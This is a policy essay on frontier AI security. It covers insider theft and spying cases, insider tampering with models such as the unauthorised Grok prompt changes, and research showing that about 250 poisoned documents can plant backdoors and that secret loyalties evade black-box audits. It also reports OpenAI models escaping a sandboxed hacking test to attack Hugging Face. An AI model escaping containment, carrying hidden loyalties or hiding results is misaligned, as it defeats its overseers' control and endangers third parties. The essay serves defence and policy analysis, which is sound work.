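Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. A good reason for this view is that the company suffers only part of the harm from a theft. If a foreign army uses stolen weights to attack hospitals, the harm to the hospitals is much greater than the developer's lost sales. A company that spends only enough to protect its own profits will therefore spend less on security than the public needs. Competition adds to the problem because a developer that slows down for security may lose customers to one that doesn't.

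*Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that the government should share its intelligence and security expertise because China could steal the most advanced American models and quickly adapt them. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2025) goes further and compares AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities, for which disclosure rules and oversight after the fact would be far too weak. The comparison is fair for the attacker but less so for the defence, because AI laboratories have to answer millions of strangers over the internet, and a model, unlike nuclear fuel, can be copied without removing the original.

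*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes a national programme to make SL5 available in case the country needs it. The work would cover hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations. According to IFP, the leading laboratories can have up to billions of lines of code, far too many for their staff to check by hand. IFP wants the NSA and CISA to improve methods for auditing such code and share them with the companies. This is one of the more attractive proposals, because a developer could use the methods without giving an agency permanent access to its network.

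The value of protecting weights and code depends partly on how far American models are ahead of Chinese ones. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* put the Chinese lag at seven to ten months, and IAPS put it at about seven to eight. If those estimates hold, stealing one set of weights saves a Chinese developer less than a year. Protection is most valuable before a model is released, and it loses value as open-weight models catch up. But a spy who stayed inside a laboratory could steal every new model and method, which might eliminate the Chinese lag.

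### What it would cost

The most obvious drawback of SL5 is that it would slow developers down. It puts security ahead of keeping the service running, so engineers might not be allowed to connect a laptop to a failing system to find the fault. A company under these rules would release fewer models and repair them more slowly. If the rules applied only to American companies, those companies would lose part of the lead the rules were meant to protect.

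Government-standard vetting could also exclude many of the foreign researchers American laboratories rely on. Some of them would join competitors abroad and take what they remember with them. Tighter secrecy would make it harder for outside scientists to check a developer's safety claims, and a company might call an embarrassing result a security matter to avoid publishing it.

RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. An agency that installs a model on its own network also creates another copy of the weights to protect. Government Executive (2026) reports a growing view in the White House that agencies have been too slow to adopt frontier AI, so more of them may soon install models this way.

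Leicht, in *Locked Down*, accepts that the risks are real and expects the state to take more control whatever critics say. He worries that this will put frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees", and wants security measures that distribute some of that power. The eighteen days in June when two Anthropic models went offline support his worry to some extent. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, treats that shutdown as a sign that the government lacks intermediate options. A developer that relied on the government for its guards, vetting and network monitoring would find a shutdown order even harder to resist.

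Much of the improvement does not require that degree of dependence. According to RAND, reaching SL3 involves removing unnecessary ways in, restricting access and preparing for insider threats. A rich company can do this with its own staff. A RAND study of security enforcement in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries found that a working system needs capable leadership, clear requirements, compliance checks and enforcement. Section 4(c) provides expertise but no checks or enforcement. Congress could require the largest developers to reach SL3 and have independent auditors verify it, while the agencies concentrated on intelligence and on research for the higher levels. The companies would remain exposed to a top-priority operation by a major state for some years, but at present no outsider can confirm that they would stop a criminal gang.

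## Theft and spying by employees

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access steals, spies, sabotages or is careless. Court papers and press reports describe in some detail what employees of AI developers did, or allegedly did, in three American cases. A jury has convicted one of the men, a former Google engineer. No trial has yet tested the accusations against the other two, who worked at xAI and OpenAI.

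### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. His job gave him access to confidential documents about the data centres where Google trains large models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he copied them to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The documents covered Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, and a networking component. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, and they presented over 2,000 pages at the trial.

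By June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer with a Chinese start-up. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and that November he circulated a document proposing to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports prosecutors' claims that he did not tell Google about either company and that an intern used his badge at the office while he was in China.

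According to the March 2024 indictment, he avoided immediate detection by pasting text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. Google first noticed an upload in December 2023, when he added more files to a second account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Later that month he resigned, and Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Google then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, about nineteen months after the first.

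In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts on 20 August for insufficient evidence of this, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The timing of Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai probably hurt the prosecution. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that he offered in the application to help China build computing infrastructure. He applied in late 2023, months after the uploads, and the judge was considering what he knew or intended between May 2022 and April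 2023.

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to 12 months minus one day in prison and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years, but the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too lenient. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement and argued that the publicity would deter others. A prison term of less than a year is a modest deterrent for someone who hopes to found a company on stolen designs, although Ding has also lost his career and may have to leave the United States. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

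### xAI and a departing engineer

The main account of the second case comes from the accuser, xAI. Its *Complaint* (2025) against Xuechen Li, filed on 28 August 2025, states that he joined in February 2024 as one of its first twenty or so engineers. It says he helped train Grok, xAI's main model, and had access to components across the company's whole range of technology.

xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage that he controlled. That day he also received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. According to the complaint, he renamed and compressed the files and deleted his browser history and system logs. xAI says that it discovered the copying on 11 August in a routine review of security logs, seventeen days after the event and ten days after Li's last day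 at work. It also says that he admitted the theft in a handwritten document and in meetings, with his lawyer present.

The complaint lists xAI's precautions, including background checks, security training, encrypted disks and a written security policy. These measures are sensible, but none prevents an engineer from copying files he is allowed to read. xAI describes the stolen material as "cutting-edge AI technologies with features superior to those offered by ChatGPT". A company suing a former employee has a strong incentive to describe its losses this way, and outsiders cannot judge from the description how much a competitor would have gained.

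xAI separately sued OpenAI over the alleged theft of its secrets by departing staff. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit for good on 15 June 2026. As Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains, she held that asking a new employee to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so. The ruling was about OpenAI's conduct and did not clear or condemn Li.

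The FBI was investigating Li in February 2026. The lawyer Sarah Tishler, in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v OpenAI Lawsuit*, points out that xAI could use his silence against him in the civil case, while anything he said could help the criminal investigation.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and US permanent resident, became an engineer at OpenAI in July 2025. The FBI alleges that for about a month, until 16 September 2026, he used an AI tool at work to look up meeting rooms and their calendars. Around 28 September, he allegedly plugged a thumb-sized recorder, hidden in toilet paper, into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI found the recorder on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*.

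The room had no security camera at the time. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that cameras elsewhere had recorded Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, though he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera inside. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's press release, reports that he allegedly entered on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. That day he also left a bag in another room, where security staff found a similar recorder alongside his wallet. OpenAI says it used its own models to trace the first device to him. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

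OpenAI reported "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The complaint, as The Korea Times describes it, gives no motive for the recordings. On 6 November he pleaded not guilty to one count of illegally intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors can prove that charge without showing that the conversations contained trade secrets or that a foreign government wanted them.

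They have since described a much larger collection. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, reports their claim that his laptop held more than 160 hours of audio, including a meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. They also accuse him of photographing a confidential document with the terms of a deal between OpenAI and another company. Executives used the conference room to discuss research, product plans and partnerships.

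Prosecutors say the recordings include dozens of meetings over about three weeks in September. If they are right, the recording began well before anyone looked behind the television, and OpenAI took longer than the two days between 28 and 30 September to notice it.

Prosecutors also say that Alfozan was in contact with the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister, and used OpenAI's Codex tool to search for details of the company's meetings with Saudi officials. The contacts alone prove little, because he was well known in Saudi technology circles and hosted a round table that the minister attended. His lawyers say there is no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer.

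A week before the 24 November bail hearing, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At the hearing, prosecutor Nick Parker said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements could be true, since an employee may hold such material lawfully. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* quotes Judge Alex Tse: "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. ABC Color's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026) lists other conditions, including electronic monitoring, a curfew and a ban on contact with OpenAI staff.

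Judge Chhabria, who presided over Ding's trial, has set the former OpenAI engineer's trial for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). The defence had asked for a speedy trial but now plans to seek a delay.

### What the cases have in common

| | Ding, Google | Li, xAI | Alfozan, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Confidential documents on AI data centres | Components across the company's technology | Engineer's access, but none to the executive room |
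| What he took or allegedly took | Over 2,000 pages on chips, software and networking | Confidential files from a work laptop | Recordings of meetings; a photographed document |
| How the company noticed | A later upload, then a search of his network history | A review of security logs | A recorder behind a television |
| Time until it noticed | About 19 months | 17 days | 2 days after the alleged placement; perhaps weeks after the first recording |
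| Evidence of a foreign state's role | Not enough for the espionage counts | None public | Alleged contacts; no charge of spying |
| Position in December 2026 | Sentenced to just under a year; appealing | Civil suit; FBI investigation reported in February | On bail; trial due in January |

All three men were engineers, and none is known to have taken a model's weights. Their methods required no advanced hacking: uploading files and copying from a laptop are ordinary office tasks, and even the recorder was crude, according to prosecutors. Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of weights by days, but they would have made little difference to Ding. If each of his 2,000 pages took up 100 kilobytes, he could have sent all 200 megabytes in under four minutes at 1 megabyte a second.

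Two of the cases involved a move to another company. Ding was talking to a start-up within weeks of his first upload, and Li allegedly copied files three days before he resigned. A developer could therefore search an employee's recent network activity on the day they give notice. If xAI had done so, it might have caught the alleged copying while Li still worked there. The search would not have stopped Ding in time, because he stayed at Google for more than a year and a half after his first upload.

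In each case the company noticed after the material had left its control, or after someone had allegedly begun recording. It could then call the FBI, sue or recover a laptop, but it could not make anyone forget a design. Prosecutors also had an easier task with the Google documents than they would have had if Ding had only memorized an idea.

### Undetected thefts and state direction

Three cases are too few to show how often employees steal, and they are not a random sample. They exclude thieves whom no company noticed and those whom a company quietly dismissed. If companies catch half of all thieves, three known cases suggest a total of six, but if they catch one in fifty, the total is 150. The court papers contain no evidence about which rate is closer to the truth. The detection times are also misleading because they exclude thefts that companies have not yet noticed.

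The men's nationalities are equally poor evidence of whether foreign staff are more likely to steal, which matters for vetting. Two are Chinese and one is Saudi, but foreigners make up a large share of AI researchers in the United States, and investigators may look harder at foreign employees. Nobody can use these cases to compare theft rates among foreign and other staff without knowing who else has stolen and escaped notice.

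None of the three cases proves that a government directed the employee. An older case at Twitter illustrates what such proof can require. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, prosecutors accused Abouammo and a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, of giving Saudi officials private information about Twitter users, including dissidents. They also accused Abouammo of giving the FBI false documents about payments he had received from a Saudi official. In August 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors could identify an official who wanted the data, an employee who supplied it and payments to that employee. The case is not evidence against Alfozan, whom nobody has charged with acting for a government.

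The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had alerted Twitter to Saudi efforts to recruit Alzabarah. The threat intelligence that NSPM-11 offers developers could include such warnings. Agencies are reluctant to reveal this intelligence in court, so a lack of proof that a state directed an employee is weaker evidence of the state's innocence than a lack of proof would be for an ordinary crime.

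The public record shows what can happen more clearly than how often it happens. One engineer with ordinary access took a large collection of valuable designs from a company with a strong security team, and the theft went undetected for nineteen months. A trained spy would probably have avoided some of his mistakes, such as appearing at an investor event as the head of a rival company. None of the three men is accused of changing a model or its safeguards, so their cases provide no evidence about sabotage.

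### Counter-intelligence hiring

Developers have begun recruiting people to catch spies. Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks hiring, calls counter-intelligence recruitment a new phenomenon at frontier AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have advertised more such jobs in the last couple of years, mostly with salaries between $200,000 and about $500,000. The advertisements show growing demand, but not how many people the companies have hired or whether they have caught any spies.

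OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, the former NSA director who announced the AI Security Center, to its board in June 2024. It is now seeking a senior investigator with counter-intelligence skills. Anthropic has added David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, to its national security advisory council. It is also recruiting an engineer to track sophisticated attackers. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, has built an "Intelligence Fusion Centre" and wants an intelligence officer in Taiwan with at least ten years' experience in counter-intelligence.

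Such staff look for signs that log-monitoring software misses. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer at the consultancy Control Risks, teaches executives that a seemingly chance meeting at a gym or coffee shop may be an attempt to recruit or blackmail them. An investigator can also ask why an engineer keeps appearing outside a room he has no reason to enter. But many innocent employees come under the same scrutiny.

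Former officials know how foreign services recruit people and whom to call in Washington, but Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, says that demand for people with relevant experience exceeds supply. Companies pay well above government salaries, so they may be hiring some people the agencies would have liked to keep. Once hired, these former officials may also lack influence over the staff with the most sensitive knowledge. Aernout Reijmer, ASML's former security chief, estimates that 90% of the companies he knows completely ignore the risk of a spy targeting an executive.

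## What an engineer could change in safety-critical code

An engineer who tampers with a model changes the original, but no files go missing, and the company could sell the altered model for months without noticing. Copying a model to steal it does not alter the original and may show up in a log.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) divide such attacks into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model less capable or more expensive to run, and ordinary performance tests usually reveal it. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker. In its simplest form, the model has a political bias, which testers can find by asking it enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The most ambitious form is a secret loyalty, where the model looks for ways to advance somebody's interests in many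 situations. Banerjee and Aarne think current models cannot scheme for an attacker in this way but may soon be able to.

An engineer can also change the software around the model. This is often easier than changing the model itself, because staff edit filters, instructions and alarm settings every day.

### From training data to deployment

The imagined company in the first section begins with a huge collection of text and uses software to filter out dangerous or suspicious documents. An engineer who maintains this software could loosen the filter to let planted documents through. Outsiders can attack this stage too, by publishing documents they hope the company will collect. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. But outsiders cannot be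 sure which documents will get through the filter because, unlike an insider, they cannot read its code.

The company next trains the model on selected examples and rewards it for good answers, a stage called post-training. The model learns to refuse dangerous requests during this stage, and an engineer could alter the examples or the scoring so that the model refuses less often. Most of the data is private, so an attacker usually needs inside access. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check the data less strictly than text from the internet because they expect attacks from outside.

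After training, an engineer could drop a safety test, lower the pass mark or record a failure as a pass. This wouldn't change the model, but it would hide faults that somebody else had introduced, deliberately or not. Someone could also replace the tested weights with a different version before release. To detect this, Banerjee and Aarne recommend a checksum, a short code computed from the weights file that changes if the file does. A matching checksum shows only that nobody has altered the weights since the company signed them, so it wouldn't reveal tampering during training.

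Once the model is in use, an engineer could exempt a customer or a topic from its filters, and other users would see no difference. An engineer could also change the system prompt, the written instructions the model receives before each conversation. This requires no training and can change the model's behaviour within minutes.

Switching off a monitoring alarm makes every other kind of tampering harder to discover. Network isolation keeps a model under test from reaching other computers. An engineer could weaken it by opening a connection to install missing software and forgetting to close it.

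The stage affects how easily the company can undo the damage. It can restore an old filter or prompt in minutes, but anything the model learned in training is in the weights, and restoring the old training code won't remove it. The company would have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier copy, if it knew which copies were clean. An attacker can see immediately whether a change to a filter works, but may have to wait weeks to learn whether planted training data has had any effect.

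American law also covers tampering less clearly than theft. If no foreign government is involved, Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. As far as they know, no court has decided whether the Act covers employees who subvert a model using access their employer gave them.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

The clearest public case involves Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, noticed that Grok would not use certain sources. Using a setting that displays the model's reasoning, they saw that its instructions included "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had "pushed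 the change without asking".

Babuschkin also said that the employee thought the change would help, and that xAI reversed it once users reported it (The Decoder, *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims*, 2025). Nolan called the change "unapproved" in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). If Babuschkin's account is right, a single engineer could alter what the chatbot told the public about his own employer and the president without anyone else's approval.

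It happened again less than three months later. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that in the early hours of 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about other subjects. xAI said someone had changed the prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic, which violated its policies. This time the company had a review process for prompts, but it "was circumvented", according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

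How the change got past the review is still unclear. xAI did not disclose the method or the person responsible, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Grok's replies to users described a prompt instructing it to accept the genocide claim as real, but chatbots often make up such details. The public version of events therefore comes almost entirely from xAI, which had a reason to blame one disobedient employee rather than a general failure of management.

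The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* lists three measures that xAI announced afterwards:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code.
- It would tighten its reviews so that no employee could change a prompt alone.
- It would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The stricter review addresses the fault most directly. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders object to a bad instruction, but only if Grok actually uses the published version, which they cannot check. The monitoring team should shorten the time before xAI notices a problem. In both cases users noticed first, because Grok's behaviour was so odd. A change that made its answers slightly more favourable to one politician could have lasted much longer.

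These measures also did little to prevent harmful changes made openly. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that in July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and that Turkey blocked some access to it. xAI later blamed a code update. A reviewer who would refuse a change that looks wrong may well approve one whose effects nobody has foreseen.

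### Malice, coercion, carelessness and shortcuts

A spy could weaken a filter, but so could an employee who was frightened, tired or trying to help. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists personal grievances, misguided ideology and espionage for a foreign state among the reasons for deliberate harm. Junior staff could do such harm too. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on hidden triggers in AI, repeats a Chinese news report that an intern sabotaged the training of a model by manipulating code. It calls this an allegation and notes that little information is available.

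Executives may be more dangerous than interns. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews of their own conduct. An executive who wanted a model with a secret loyalty would probably need engineers to build it, and some of them might believe the instruction was legitimate.

An engineer may be coerced into tampering with a model because he fears losing his job or because a foreign service threatens his family. He may have no grudge, no debts and a clean record, so the usual warning signs would be missing. His company is more likely to learn about the threat if he can report it without being punished.

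In 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their safeguards removed, when they escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The staff who ran the tests did not act maliciously. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) explains that the test environment was not completely cut off, because OpenAI had allowed the models a very limited connection to install software from an internal store. The models exploited a flaw in the store's software, unknown to both OpenAI and the supplier, and reached the internet.

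It would be unfair to call OpenAI careless for not knowing about an undiscovered flaw, but the company chose to allow the connection. Jessica Ji, the Georgetown analyst, told Gold that companies should isolate such tests more aggressively, even if engineers have to fly to a data centre to plug in, and should be able to cut a model's network access by hand. OpenAI's monitoring is better evidence of carelessness. According to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, OpenAI's models had been misbehaving on its servers for two months before the attack, and the company did not notice for most of that time. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar attacks by their own models.

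Engineers may become more careless as they write less of the code themselves. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that Claude now writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code. It warns that a capable model could fudge numbers or hide inconvenient results in the experiments that researchers rely on. An engineer who approves hundreds of lines of model-written code without reading them can let a harmful change through.

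An engineer who takes a well-meant shortcut, by contrast, knows he is skipping a step and thinks it is worth it. The February change to Grok was such a shortcut, by Babuschkin's account. Competition encourages these shortcuts. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to that work.

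Shortcuts are probably the most common of the four, though companies publish too little to count them. If engineers often skip reviews to save time, a spy who skips one to weaken a safeguard will not stand out, and if caught, he can claim he was only trying to help. A rule that a second engineer must approve every change works against all four motives, because the company can stop a change without knowing why somebody wants to make it.

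### How much poisoned data it takes

The Grok changes were easy to see because they affected the prompt. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much planted data it would take to put a backdoor into the weights in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data that were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain trigger.

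At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, though 100 were too few. The largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, or about one token in 620,000. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

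Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave finished models further training. The trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of harmless data, even when the researchers increased the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still behaved normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests would probably have missed the backdoor.

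An engineer with access to the training data could easily add 250 documents. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a language model of any size. This goes further than the experiment, because the largest model tested was about 77 times smaller than a trillion-parameter model, like the imagined one whose weights fill a terabyte. Producing gibberish is also much simpler than, say, writing subtly insecure code for one government.

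The results show that planting a simple backdoor takes little data, but the researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive the post-training that a commercial model goes through. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

### Searching for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, tested whether people could find an objective deliberately planted in a model. The researchers trained the model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams who did not know this to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the weights and the training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only question the model, did not find it.

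The experiment was small and used one model, and the three successful teams had more than one advantage over the fourth, so it cannot show which kind of access mattered most. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, from flattery to secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to confess. Another AI model acted as the investigator and had ten guesses to name the behaviour.

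The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when its only tool was ordinary conversation. The best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to complete, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for looking inside the weights helped less. This is surprising after the success of Marks's three teams, but the AI investigator, a small and cheap model, may have used those tools badly. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that the investigator could get good evidence from a tool and still not draw the right conclusion. The best tool helped mostly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It made little difference with models that had learned from example conversations and then had the strongest training against confessing.

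The investigator at least knew that something was hidden in each model. In a real audit, most models will presumably be clean, and an auditor who finds nothing after a week cannot tell whether the model is clean or something in it is well hidden.

### Hidden loyalties

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested the case closest to what a spy or an ambitious executive might want. They gave three small models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, a hidden loyalty to one politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently, in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger this behavior. They almost never did so for other politicians or for users without such views.

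When auditors could only question the models, five standard techniques never worked, even if the auditors knew what kind of user would trigger the hidden behavior. Once they knew which politician the model served, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts. Each rate is based on only 30 answers, so the exact figures are imprecise, but knowing the name made a large difference. An intelligence agency might sometimes be able to supply it. If intercepted messages showed that a foreign ministry had recruited an engineer, testers would know whose interests to ask about.

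Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model read 100 examples from the training set and rate how worrying each was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven examples with the worst rating came from the poisoned part. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three worst-rated examples did. Correctly flagging a single poisoned example would be enough to start an investigation.

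Whether this would work at a large developer depends on the training stage. At the 3% level, the two false alarms came from roughly 97 harmless examples, a rate of about 2%. A 13-billion-parameter model trains on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if each has a thousand tokens. At the same rate, screening them would produce more than five million false alarms, and 250 poisoned documents would be very hard to find among them. A post-training set of 100,000 examples would produce about 2,000 false alarms, which a small team could read in a few weeks. Screening is therefore most practical for the private data that only insiders can reach, but it is still unreliable because attackers can disguise their examples. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even with exact information about how the attack worked.

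The laboratory loyalty was narrow and somewhat fragile. It appeared less reliably when an automated auditor ran the conversations. Instilling it required the whole set of about 60,000 training conversations, while a simple trigger took fewer than 1,000 examples with the same setup. This supports a point in *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, a LessWrong forum discussion, that a goal may need much more data than a trigger does. The figure of 250 documents may therefore not apply to loyalties, and nobody has yet tested whether it does.

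*A research agenda for secret loyalties* says that researchers have demonstrated parts of a more ambitious attack, but nobody has publicly combined them in a frontier model. The research shows that poisoning data from the web is practical and that some hidden behaviours survive safety training. The paper behind the agenda, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, cites one model in public use that systematically consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged that the behaviour was unintended and attributed it to information the model had about its own origins. If that is right, a model can acquire something like a loyalty without anyone planting it, so investigators who find a loyalty cannot assume that an engineer is to blame.

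The NSA's examination before release would probably miss a well-hidden loyalty, because a model that favours one politician can still score normally on hacking tests. Examiners who received the model without its training data or weights would be in the same position as Marks's fourth team. Banerjee and Aarne want the intelligence agencies to test how well developers protect their training systems, and private specialists to try to poison the models. The joint exercises that NSPM-11 offers could include both, if a company agreed to let outsiders tamper with a copy of its training process.

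## Vetting, access limits and code review

Tests on a finished model often miss hidden backdoors, so a developer is better off stopping a harmful change before it reaches the model. Most of the controls that can do this are ones that banks, defence contractors and intelligence agencies have used on their own staff for decades. None works against every kind of insider.

### What each control catches

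| Control | Theft of files | Spying on people and plans | Tampering with a model or its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before hiring | A record of theft, a false CV | Undeclared foreign employers or funding | Very little, unless the person has done it before |
| Continuing checks | New debts, a second job, a company set up abroad | New contacts with foreign officials | Grievances and threats, if somebody reports them |
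| Access only to what the job needs | Limits how much one person can copy | Limits what one person can look up, but not what he overhears | Limits which filters, data and settings one person can change |
| Approval by a second person | Helps only if moving the files needs approval | No help | Can stop the change before it takes effect |
| Tamper-evident logs | Show afterwards who copied what | Show searches, but not conversations | Show who changed what, and when |
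| Watching for unusual behaviour | Large uploads at odd hours | Odd searches, visits to the wrong rooms | Skipped reviews, disabled alarms |

Pre-employment checks confirm a person's identity and work history, and for sensitive jobs they may also cover finances and foreign ties. Saxena's *Google, OpenAI Scrutinise Staff Amid Fear of China Spying* cites a June 2024 Financial Times report that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening. One supplier, Strider Technologies, collects data on how foreign agencies recruit, for example through Chinese "talent plans" with high pay, and its software flags people for closer review.

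Such a check covers a person's conduct only up to the day it is done. Google hired Linwei Ding three years before his first known upload, and he applied to a Chinese talent programme a year after that upload. Aviv Nahum, who runs a start-up that sells insider-risk software, argues in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal report, that companies traditionally verify someone's identity and then trust whatever that person does, which misses threats that develop later.

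Continuing checks depend heavily on what staff report. An OpenAI training scenario describes a spy who kept turning up at a San Francisco playground with a child and asked an employee about work. Employees also learn to leave clothes with the company's logo at home and to wipe whiteboards in case somebody has recruited the cleaners. These measures are harder to apply to executives. "Security teams don't have a veto," the recruiter Kathy Lavinder said about executives' private lives in a Reuters report published by The Straits Times.

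Limiting access is awkward at a company whose researchers are used to reading each other's work. According to The Indian Express, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access could see the details of projects unrelated to their job. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights. The size of the shared repository may once have deterred thieves, but they can now use an AI agent to search it.

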